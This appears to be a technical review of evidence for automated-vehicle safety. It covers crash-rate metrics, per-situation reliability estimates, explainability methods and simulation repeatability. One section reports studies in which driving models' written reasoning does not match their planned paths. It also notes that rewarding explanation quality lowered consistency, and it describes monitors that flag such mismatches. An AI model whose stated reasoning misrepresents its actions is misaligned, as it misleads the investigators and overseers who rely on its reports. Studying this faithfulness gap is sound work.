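An acceptance criterion for the vehicle is usually a limit on harm, such as one serious injury to a pedestrian in 100 million miles. To derive a limit for the detector, engineers have to estimate everything that happens between a miss and an injury. In simplified form:

injuries per mile = sum over situations of (E × M × B × S)

Here E is the number of encounters per mile in which the car must brake for a pedestrian. M is the chance that the detector misses the pedestrian for too long to prevent a collision, not the share of single images in which it misses someone. B is the chance that nothing else prevents the collision, and S is the chance that the collision causes a serious injury.

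In an invented example, a vehicle meets a certain situation once every 10,000 miles, or 10,000 times in 100 million miles. The first sensor misses a fraction M of these encounters, a second sensor fails in one of every 50 misses, and one collision in four is serious. The expected number of injuries is then 10,000 × M × 0.02 × 0.25, or 50M, so M must be at most 2 percent to keep it at or below one. If the second sensor is another camera that also performs poorly in the dark, and it fails in half the cases where the first one does, M must be at most 0.08 percent, a limit 25 times stricter.

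This is why the 2022 NIST panel found it hard to turn vehicle-level measures into component tests. The same detector may be adequate in one car and unacceptable in another, depending heavily on B, which is hard to measure because it involves two failures at once.

### Estimating performance by situation

Splitting a metric by driving condition leaves little data for the rare conditions, and a simple percentage does not show how little. To keep track of this, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose, in *CUBICS*, to divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate a component's reliability separately in each. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component processes real driving but controls nothing. Every correct or failed detection updates the estimate for that situation. If the system is only 80 percent sure which situation it is in, a failure counts as 0.8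 of a failure there and 0.2 elsewhere.

Each estimate has a separate value for uncertainty. With r successes and f failures, the belief that the component works is r/(r + f + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + f + 2). Without other information, the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty. With no data, the expected success rate is 50 percent and the uncertainty is 1, and the uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. CUBICS then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall figure.

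Herd and colleagues first tried this in a simulation of 5,000 driving cycles, in which they set the failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. The estimates converged on these rates but stayed less certain for rare combinations. They then trained the detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, and tested it on the collection's validation images.

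| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total. If the detector had missed all of them, the overall detection rate would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, they got the same overall rate, 0.653, but its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled figure.

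They conclude that the foggy situation calls for more testing or a restriction on use. The data support the stronger conclusion that the detector probably performs worse in fog. If its true detection rate there were 65 percent and the detections were independent, it would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 tries. Several of the 22 may appear in the same image, which would weaken this calculation without changing the conclusion.

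Wrong situation labels can distort the method's estimates. As Herd and colleagues moved clear-weather results into the fog category, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Starting assumptions also affect the estimates where data are scarce. Raising the assumed prior success rate from 10 to 90 percent raised the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but hardly changed the one for clear days.

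CUBICS also treats all misses as equally serious and assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in a group that the chosen conditions don't separate out, such as people in dark clothing at night. Adding conditions would help, but ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, many with almost no data. So far they have tested the method on one component at a time, and they leave testing on several connected components for later work.

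### Late evidence and software updates

The main objection to judging by outcomes is that the evidence comes too late. A new system has no driverless miles, so something else must justify the first ones. Evidence about rare events takes the longest to collect, and by the time enough miles have been driven, the software has changed. *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, makes this point about frequent updates. It also notes that driverless services operate in limited areas, which makes them harder to compare with general driving.

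Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles across software versions, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The pooled figure measures the programme's overall record, but the latest version could be worse than earlier ones without changing the total much. Suppose a company released a new version every eight weeks and drove 4 million miles a week, so that each version covered 32 million miles. With no serious-injury crashes, the 3/n rule would put a version's rate below about 0.09 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.21. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 9 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the national rate. A fleet this large could therefore check each version's serious-injury rate against the human rate, though only after release, and it could not do the same for deaths.

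Defenders of the outcome view reply that testers can measure results without waiting for crashes, for example by simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Developers can rerun such a test on every new version before release. But the test covers only situations that somebody has thought to include, and repeated runs of one simulator can give different results.

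Another way is to count near misses, which are much more common than crashes. NIST's *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, a project page from 2026, combines both ideas in four levels of evaluation:

1. Measure how close each simulated drive comes to a crash. One measure is the time to collision, which is two seconds for a car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres a second. Another is how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the crash, which in this case is 2.5 metres per second squared.
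2. Simulate forward from those measurements to predict the likely outcome while the drive is still running.
3. Replay the scenario with other actions, and compare what the vehicle did with the best choice available.
4. Look for patterns across many scenarios, such as a vehicle that regularly yields too late.

The third level goes beyond counting crashes. A car that avoids a cyclist by luck would pass a test based on crashes alone, but the replay could show that it should have braked a second earlier. NIST plans to build its scenarios partly from real crash data and to run them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Companies would not have to disclose their software, since the tests use only the vehicle's actions. NIST will leave the pass marks to regulators and industry.

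This plan has no published results yet. NIST intends to use a physical research vehicle to check that the simulated metrics are meaningful on real systems. It would also have to show that vehicles with fewer near misses have fewer serious crashes. A car that brakes hard for shadows might keep a good distance from pedestrians and still cause rear-end collisions.

Near-miss counts from real roads can also be too low if they depend on the vehicle's own sensors. If the detector misses a man in dark clothing and the car passes close to him, the log may not include a near miss. A simulator has the position of every pedestrian, so it would record the event, but only if the scenario included a man in dark clothing.

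## The view that explanations should count as safety evidence

Supporters of explainability want evidence that engineers can collect before release and that is relevant to untested situations. An engineer who knows which parts of an image a detector relies on can predict some of its failures before anyone gets hurt.

If an explanation shows that a detector relies on the stripes of a crossing, for example, the developer can expect it to miss people on unmarked roads and can add training images of people away from crossings. *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (2021) applied this idea to an image-recognition model for a pedestrian underpass. It proposed that the software that retrains and tests a model should also analyse heat maps automatically and flag a model that responds to invalid parts of the image.

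Explanations also help engineers fix faults in a network. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, in *WP1 State of the Art*, a report for a French project on approving automated vehicles, point out that ordinary training does nothing to make a network understandable to people. Engineers who cannot find the cause of a malfunction have trouble correcting it. They call trust without such understanding "more akin to a religious faith than an engineering process".

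Crash investigators also need explanations. If the car stored its camera images and the company kept the exact software version, an investigator can rerun the detector on the last few seconds before the crash. Hiding one part of the image at a time may show whether the detector missed a man because of his dark coat or because of a lamp post behind him. The answer, which a crash rate does not provide, affects what happens to every other car with the same software.

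ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, gives this view some official support. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) reports that the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail item in validation or testing. The standard's bibliography (ISO, 2022) includes a paper on "Clever Hans" predictors, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.

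A pass/fail item for a pedestrian detector might require that hiding the person removes the detection in at least 99 percent of test images, and that hiding the crossing removes it in at most 1 percent (both figures are invented). Somebody has to choose the explanation method and the thresholds, and the choice of method can determine whether the detector passes.

### Heat maps

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which describe the whole trained model. A crash investigator mainly needs a local explanation. An assessor who has to approve a detector would prefer a global one, but the most common methods for images explain one output at a time.

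A saliency map, or heat map, colours the parts of an image that mattered most to a neural network's output. The simplest version uses derivatives. The engineer runs the image through the network and notes the score for "pedestrian", then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The pixels with the largest effect get the strongest colour.

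Grad-CAM, the method in the underpass study, works on a coarser scale. The later layers of an image network contain many small grids of numbers, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

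Here Aₖ is the k-th grid and αₖ is its weight.

A third version needs no access to the network's internals. The engineer covers one patch of the image with black pixels, runs the detector again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this for every patch. Régnier and colleagues warn that such methods may not work on images that are too far from the data the model was trained on. A street with a black square in it is such an image, so the score may fall because the square is unfamiliar, regardless of what it hides.

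Derivatives have a different weakness, which is that they describe only tiny changes. If the detector is already almost certain, brightening any one pixel barely changes the score, so the map may be faint even over the person. Heat maps are also ambiguous. Fresz and colleagues note that a highlighted area does not show whether the model used an object's shape or its texture. A bright patch over a pedestrian's legs could mean that the network recognises the legs or the stripes behind them.

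### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a detector, the "players" are features of the image and the "winnings" are its confidence that a pedestrian is present. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature its average contribution. For feature i out of n:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

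The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the detector's confidence when only those features are visible. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in confidence when i is added to S.

Take an image with two features, the outline of a person (a) and the stripes of a crossing (b). The detector's confidence is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with the outline alone, 0.3 with the stripes alone and 0.9 with both. There are two orderings, so each gets a weight of one half:

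- outline: ½ × (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5
- stripes: ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The two values add up to 0.8, the rise in confidence from 0.1 to 0.9. More than a third of that rise comes from the stripes, which should worry the developer. Whether stripes have any causal link to the presence of people is a separate question.

The result depends on what counts as removing a feature. In the example, the engineer might have blacked out the stripes to measure the outline alone. If painting plain asphalt over them instead gives a confidence of 0.7, the outline's value rises to 0.6 and the stripes' value falls to 0.2. The detector now looks less dependent on the crossing, even though it has not changed.

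Exact calculation also requires a lot of computation. An image divided into 20 regions has 2²⁰ combinations of regions, which would take about a million runs of the detector. Practical tools, of which SHAP is the best known, therefore estimate the values from a sample. This adds sampling error to the uncertainty about what counts as absent.

### Concepts, counterfactuals and prototypes

Concept-based explanations are meant to resolve the ambiguity between shape and texture. To test the concept "striped", an engineer collects images with and without stripes and records the activity they produce in one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two groups. The engineer next takes images of pedestrians and checks whether a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the pedestrian score. If it would for 90 of 100 images,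 the concept scores 0.9. Directions from randomly chosen images give a baseline. The method covers many images at once, but it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For a man the detector missed at dusk, the engineer might search for the smallest increase in the brightness of his coat that makes the detector find him. The result is easy to understand and suggests a follow-up test with other dark coats. Régnier and colleagues note that changing a single pixel can alter a network's prediction, so the search needs limits to exclude changes that are small but meaningless. Several changes may also work equally well, such as a lighter coat or a darker background.

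Engineers can also design a network from the start to be easier to explain. Régnier and colleagues describe models that learn a set of typical examples, called prototypes, and compare each new image with them. A decision tree then determines the output from the presence or absence of each prototype. This structure can explain the model's decisions in general, whereas the methods applied after training mostly explain single cases.

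### Scoring an explanation

Explanations can be wrong, so they need tests of their own. Assessors usually have no correct explanation to use as a reference, and each available score measures only part of what they want to know.

A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the heat map, and tracks the detector's confidence. In an invented example, confidence starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 as the engineer removes each quarter of the image. The area under this curve is about 0.23. If removing pixels in random order gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, the area is about 0.54. The smaller area suggests that the map highlights pixels that affect the detection. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

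Both tests use damaged images, so the problem of the black square applies to them too. They can also underestimate the importance of a cue that has a substitute. If the network can recognise a person from either the head or the legs, deleting the head may hardly change its confidence, even though it used the head in the original image.

A randomisation check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and draws the saliency map again. If the two maps look alike, the method is probably tracing edges in the image rather than showing what the network learned. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the method is accurate, because two completely different maps can both be wrong.

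A stability test makes a small change to the image, such as adding slight camera noise, and compares the explanation maps before and after. Large differences make an explanation hard to use as evidence. But a method that always highlights the centre of the image would be stable regardless of what the detector does. And if the detector is erratic, a faithful explanation should change too.

An overlap score measures how much of the highlighted area falls inside the box that a human annotator drew around the pedestrian. It is easy to compute for every labelled image, but it doesn't separate the quality of the explanation from the quality of the detector. If the detector relies on the crossing's stripes, for example, an unfaithful map that outlines the person scores higher than a faithful map that highlights the crossing.

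Researchers can make the same mistake in user studies. If they ask only whether an explanation is convincing, participants may prefer a plausible map to a faithful one. It is better to give participants a task. For example, researchers can train a detector to rely on a planted cue, such as a coloured sticker, and compare how many participants find the cue with and without the explanation. The true cause is then known, but the results may not carry over to subtler faults.

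### Fifteen experts on debugging and certification

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland online about how explanation methods work in practice. Each interviewee needed knowledge of both AI certification and explanation methods, and current projects or publications on at least one of the two. Because few people qualify, the team approached candidates from their own networks. They excluded two further interviews because the interviewees lacked expertise. On the team's scale from 0 to 4, six of the 15 had the highest rating for certification and five for explanation methods, but only one had it for both.

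Two coders derived the categories from the interviews. They first coded three transcripts, compared their work in a workshop, coded the rest, and then resolved the ambiguous passages together.

The experts were fairly positive about using explanations for debugging. Several described projects in which explanations exposed errors or bias, including one with image data and one with text. Others used them to check whether a model was plausible or to understand their data better. Explanations failed for practical reasons. Some were too complex for the people who needed them, and some experts had no time to study them. Teams also found correlations that they lacked the knowledge to check. Certain methods were unstable and gave results nobody could reproduce. Many practitioners chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, although they knew it had been criticised.

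The experts expected less from explanations in certification. Almost all thought that explainability cannot truly be measured, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. One group saw little role for explanations, because limits on performance metrics already exist or because explanation methods are not robust enough. Another group, which included people who had used the methods successfully, considered them one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. In Fresz and colleagues' summary, three experts expected a low impact, three low to medium, eight medium and one medium to high.

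Two interviewees raised a problem with certification. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and they generally assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation can be incorrect even if the manufacturer is honest. Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem, so a manufacturer could pick the most favorable one. Certifiers would therefore have to examine how the manufacturer produced the explanation, which takes expertise they may not have.

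The sample is only 15 people, all of whom already worked on related topics, and unsurprisingly they all considered explainability important. Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similar experts would not have changed the main opinions. That is plausible for people in the same networks, but engineers who had tried these methods and given up on them might have been more negative. The interviews also concern AI certification in general, and most of the projects described are not about vehicles.

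### Written reasoning in driving models

Some newer end-to-end models produce explanations in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and data on the vehicle's recent motion, generates text about the scene and then outputs a path for the next few seconds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". Anyone can read such a sentence, whereas a heat map takes some training to interpret.

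The path may not be based on the text, even though the text comes first. The part of the model that plans the path usually also receives images and motion data, so it can produce a path without relying on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that in some of them the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. One reason for this design is that generating long explanations is too slow for real-time driving.

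*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the reasoning contributes to the model's planning. The researchers built a dataset of about 50,000 examples from real driving, with explanations generated by GPT-4.1, and trained versions of the same model with different information removed. The table shows their scores for a three-second plan. The open-loop score measures how closely the plans match recorded human driving, and the closed-loop score measures how well a simulated car drives when it follows them.

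| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, cameras and vehicle data | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no cameras | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning with an incompatible decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Reasoning and cameras, but no vehicle data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The "vehicle data" are the car's current state, recent movements and navigation goal, all supplied as text. The model plans almost entirely from these data and scores as well without camera images as with them. In another test, Song and colleagues swapped left and right in the car's recorded movements. In every output they inspected, the model's written reasoning still supported the correct manoeuvre, but its planned path went the other way.

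These results also count against the benchmark. If a model without cameras can score 92.92, the test mostly rewards continuing the current movement, and reasoning can do little to raise the score. Two different paths may also both score well, so a change in behaviour may not show up in the score. Manalu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how far the path moved when they edited the text.

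They tested four models. For each scene, they kept the images the same, changed the model's own text and had the model plan again. Some edits reversed the decision stated in the text, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right", while others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless symbols. To exclude the effect of wording alone, they subtracted the change in the plan that a paraphrase produced. They then compared the remaining change with the change from blanking the cameras.

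In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting or blanking out the text moved the path about 16 percent as much as blanking the cameras did. Changing what the text said moved it only about 3 percent as much. The content mattered more in Alpamayo-1.5, where rewriting the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing it did, or 19 percent of the effect of losing the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler check that needs no editing. They selected scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right, and looked at which side the planned path ended on. ORION had too few such scenes to support a conclusion.

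| Model and dataset | Scenes with a stated direction | Path went that way | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 | 46% |

For the two Alpamayo models, the stated direction predicted the path no better than chance. Some of the mismatches could arise because the check is crude for small manoeuvres. For example, a car that moves slightly to the right within its lane on a left-hand bend may still end up on the left. Even so, an investigator could not rely on these explanations to find out which manoeuvre the model had planned.

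AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, yet changing what the text says hardly moves the path. Most likely, both follow from something else, such as the images or the driving instruction the model receives. An assessor who checked only for agreement between the text and the path would therefore overrate AutoVLA's faithfulness.

### Training models to match their explanations

Developers can reward a model for consistency between its text and its path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes one of Nvidia's driving models, reports results with and without this reward. A second AI model graded the quality of the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference explanation. When the developers rewarded only this grade, it rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the consistency score for text and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When they also rewarded consistency, the consistency score rose to 0.85 and the quality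 grade stayed at 4.5.

These figures come from a small version of the model. The Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had not received this extra training. Alpamayo-1.5 had received reinforcement learning but still did not reliably follow its stated direction.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness more strictly in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in a faithful model's text, the path must turn right, and there must be no separate route through which the images can restore the original plan. Training for this directly is impractical, so they trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links in each explanation, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre.

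Training a model on Pinocchio's scores improved Foutter and colleagues' measure of faithfulness by 4 percent compared with rewarding only consistency between text and action, and by 18 percent compared with rewarding only accurate paths. They acknowledge that a model could pass all five checks and still plan by a different process from the one it describes, so passing is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. A score that developers have used in training is also weaker evidence when they present it in a safety case.

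Better explanations and better driving do not always go together. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare explanations from two versions of an Alpamayo model, one with reinforcement learning and one without, on 200 samples. The version with reinforcement learning often planned more accurate paths even where its explanation was no better or was worse. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a test of Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the image altered the planned path, in some cases enough to cause a collision, while the explanation stayed the same.

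Another approach is to take the explanation from the system that made the decision. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) derives its reasoning text from the state of the rule-based planner that produced the path, so both have the same source. A neural network that learns from such examples would still need testing, since it could learn to produce the text and the path separately. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists monitors that flag or reject mismatches between the two while the car is driving. These monitors can catch text that contradicts the path, but not text that fits the path without reflecting how it was chosen.

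### Finding faults and proving their absence

One objection to counting explanations as safety evidence is that they always leave something out, because they compress millions of calculations into a picture or a sentence. An interviewee with a background in neuroscience, quoted by Fresz and colleagues, argued that only the complete calculation from input to output truly explains an AI system, and that anything shorter is at best a justification. People also sometimes give incorrect explanations of their own quick decisions afterwards. If an assessor cannot tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, adding explanations to a safety case may increase confidence without reducing risk.

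Defenders reply that this sets the standard too high. Road tests are also partial, and nobody rejects them for that reason. An explanation only has to point to a possible fault, which engineers can then confirm by other means. If a heat map highlights the stripes, they can photograph the same person on plain asphalt and see whether the detector fails. The photographs are then the evidence, whether or not the heat map was faithful. If the map was misleading, the engineers have wasted some work.

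The reply is convincing for debugging, and it fits what the interviewed experts reported. It is less convincing for a pass/fail item, because a pass means the analysis found nothing, and how informative that is depends on how often the method finds faults that exist. Suppose one detector in five relies on the background, and the analysis flags 60 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 detectors, 20 have the fault. The analysis flags 12 of them and passes the other 8, along with 72 of the 80 sound ones. A detector that passes therefore still has a 10 percent chance of having the fault (8 of the 80 that pass), down from 20 percent.

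On these invented figures, a clean result is evidence of safety, but it only halves the risk. If the method exposed just 10 percent of faulty detectors, it would flag them no more often than sound ones, and a pass would provide no evidence of safety. A developer who wants credit for a clean analysis should therefore plant known faults in test models and publish how many the method finds. The assessor should choose the method, or at least commit to it before seeing the results, so that the developer cannot try several methods and submit the most favorable result.

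## The view that repeatable behaviour comes first

Crash rates, miss rates and heat maps all come from particular runs of a particular model. Supporters of repeatability argue that such results mean little until engineers know how much they vary from run to run. Suppose a simulated car hits a cyclist. If the crash doesn't recur when a developer reruns the scenario, the developer can't study it. If it doesn't recur after a software change, the change may have fixed the fault, or the run may just have gone differently. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that engineers need repeatable simulations to fix bugs efficiently and to trust their results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds that regression testing, which checks whether an update has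 broken something that used to work, also depends on deterministic simulation.

If a car passes a scenario with probability 0.9 on each run, independently of the other runs, it passes ten runs in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Two runs of unchanged software give different results with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. A team that runs 100 such scenarios once before an update and once after it should therefore expect about 18 changed results even if the update has no effect.

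Confirming a fix takes many runs. If the old software failed one run in ten, the new version has to pass 29 runs in a row before a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate has fallen (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports an average of about 13 minutes per scenario in the CARLA simulator. At that speed, 29 runs take more than six hours.

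### The repeatability limit

Some tests produce a measurement instead of a pass or a fail, such as the gap a car leaves in front of a pedestrian dummy. Laboratories summarise the scatter of repeated measurements with the repeatability limit:

r = 1.96 × √2 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the results over repeated runs under the same conditions. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and 95 percent of normally distributed differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Two runs of the same system should therefore differ by more than r only about one time in 20.

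If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, r is about 0.55 metres. If a single run after an update ends 0.4 metres closer to the dummy than a single run before it, that is weak evidence that braking has got worse. For two averages of ten runs each, the limit shrinks to r/√10, or about 0.18 metres, and a change of 0.4 metres would clearly exceed it.

The formula assumes that results cluster around one value in roughly a bell shape. It is misleading when a scenario has two distinct outcomes, such as a stop before the dummy and a collision at speed, and a pass rate describes such results better. The estimate of s is also rough, because with ten runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.8 times the calculated one.

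The answer also depends on what the engineer repeats, which the table separates into four levels. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices.

| What stays the same | Causes of variation | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model and input | Rounding order, hardware, batch size, sampling | Share of outputs identical to the last bit |
| Model and scenario | Timing of sensors and messages, scheduling, the simulator | Pass rate, and r for distances and speeds |
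| Model, with nearly the same input | Scores close to a decision threshold | Flips between consecutive images, and the point at which behaviour changes |
| Training method and data, with a new random seed | Starting weights, order of the training examples | Spread of scores, and share of cases on which the retrained models disagree |

### The same input to the same model

A trained network is a fixed formula, but the same image may not always give the same output, because computers round their results and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

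Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's outputs vary because of changes in batch size, the number of inputs that a graphics processor (GPU) handles together. A GPU splits long sums among many cores, and the batch size changes the order in which the numbers are added. A server groups the requests of many users, and the size of the group depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer can change with the number of other users. The lab rejects the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, because a language model's normal calculations fix the order in advance for a given batch size. Multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a GPU gives identical results.

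A car's computer has no other users, so its batch size can stay constant and it should be able to repeat a calculation exactly. Testing elsewhere is more of a problem, because a data centre that runs the detector on 32 images at a time, on another type of GPU, performs a slightly different calculation from the car's. Most of the differences are far too small to matter, but they can move a score that is very close to the detection threshold from one side to the other.

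They matter more in models that generate text, such as driving models that write out their reasoning, because each word influences the next. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on mathematics and programming problems. The models always picked the most probable word, which should remove all randomness. The researchers ran each model in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on the AIME'24 mathematics competition. BF16 and FP16 store each number in 16 bits, and FP32 uses 32.

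| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The variation starts where two candidate words are almost equally probable. In one case, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another configuration, "have" was ahead, at 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, and the two answers diverged from there. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which gives their answers more chances to diverge. The competition has only 30 problems, though, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, no standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points. A driving model that writes a sentence or two would probably vary less.

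Engineers can largely remove this variation if they accept slower computation. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program whose calculations do not depend on the batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports layer outputs identical to the last bit on three GPU designs.

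Sampling needs a separate remedy. When a model samples, it picks its words or paths at random, in proportion to their probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed controls sampling but leaves the rounding differences in place.

### The same scenario driven again

In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change its later inputs, so a tiny early difference can grow. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which calculate physics, images and traffic in parallel and are designed more for speed than for exact repetition.

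In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran one driving model ten times through each of 220 short scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario is about 150 metres long and contains a single hazard, such as a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. In 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6 percent), the number of violations differed between runs even though the model and scenario were unchanged. Collisions with other vehicles were among the least stable results. In one scenario, another car sometimes accelerated past the test car and cut in, causing a severe crash that ended the run. In other runs, it stayed slightly behind, and the test car had a milder collision and finished the route.

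The 96 may include scenarios that the car failed every time, running one red light on some runs and two on others, so fewer than 96 may have switched between pass and fail. But ten runs miss some unstable scenarios. If the car fails a scenario a tenth of the time, it will still pass every run in 35 percent of ten-run checks.

Most of this variation came from the simulator. In 217 scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor readings, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up the scene. The release that Osikowicz and colleagues tested also has a known fault in its collision detection. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results. This is not a fair comparison, because the driving model was different and the scenes had no pedestrians, but it shows that a simulator can be almost perfectly repeatable.

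CARLA can also make it hard to tell why two runs differ. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, the simulator does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it managed to place in the scene, so two runs with identical settings may contain different traffic.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already found unstable results in five combinations of simulator and driving system. They distinguish soft flakiness, the gap between the highest and lowest score over repeated runs, from hard flakiness, in which the verdict changes between pass and fail. Soft flakiness tends to grow with the number of runs, so two teams can compare their figures only if they repeat the test equally often. Between 1 and 74 percent of tests had hard flakiness, depending on the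 combination. A setup that checked only lane keeping had the lowest rate, and a modular driving system was considerably more stable than an end-to-end one.

Some of the variation comes from the vehicle's own software. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planning module always returns the same path for the same input. But its modules run in parallel and exchange messages, and small differences in timing change which messages the planner has received when it starts to calculate. In 16 of 20 runs of one scenario, the car stopped well behind a vehicle waiting at a red light. In the other four, it cut across that vehicle and hit it.

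Huai and colleagues reran each of 658 simulated collision scenarios nine times. Each round reproduced 86 to 91 percent of the collisions, and 471 of them (72 percent) recurred in all nine rounds. If every collision had had the same 88 percent chance of recurring, only about 32 percent would have done so. Most of the collisions therefore recur reliably, and the other 187 account for all the failures to recur.

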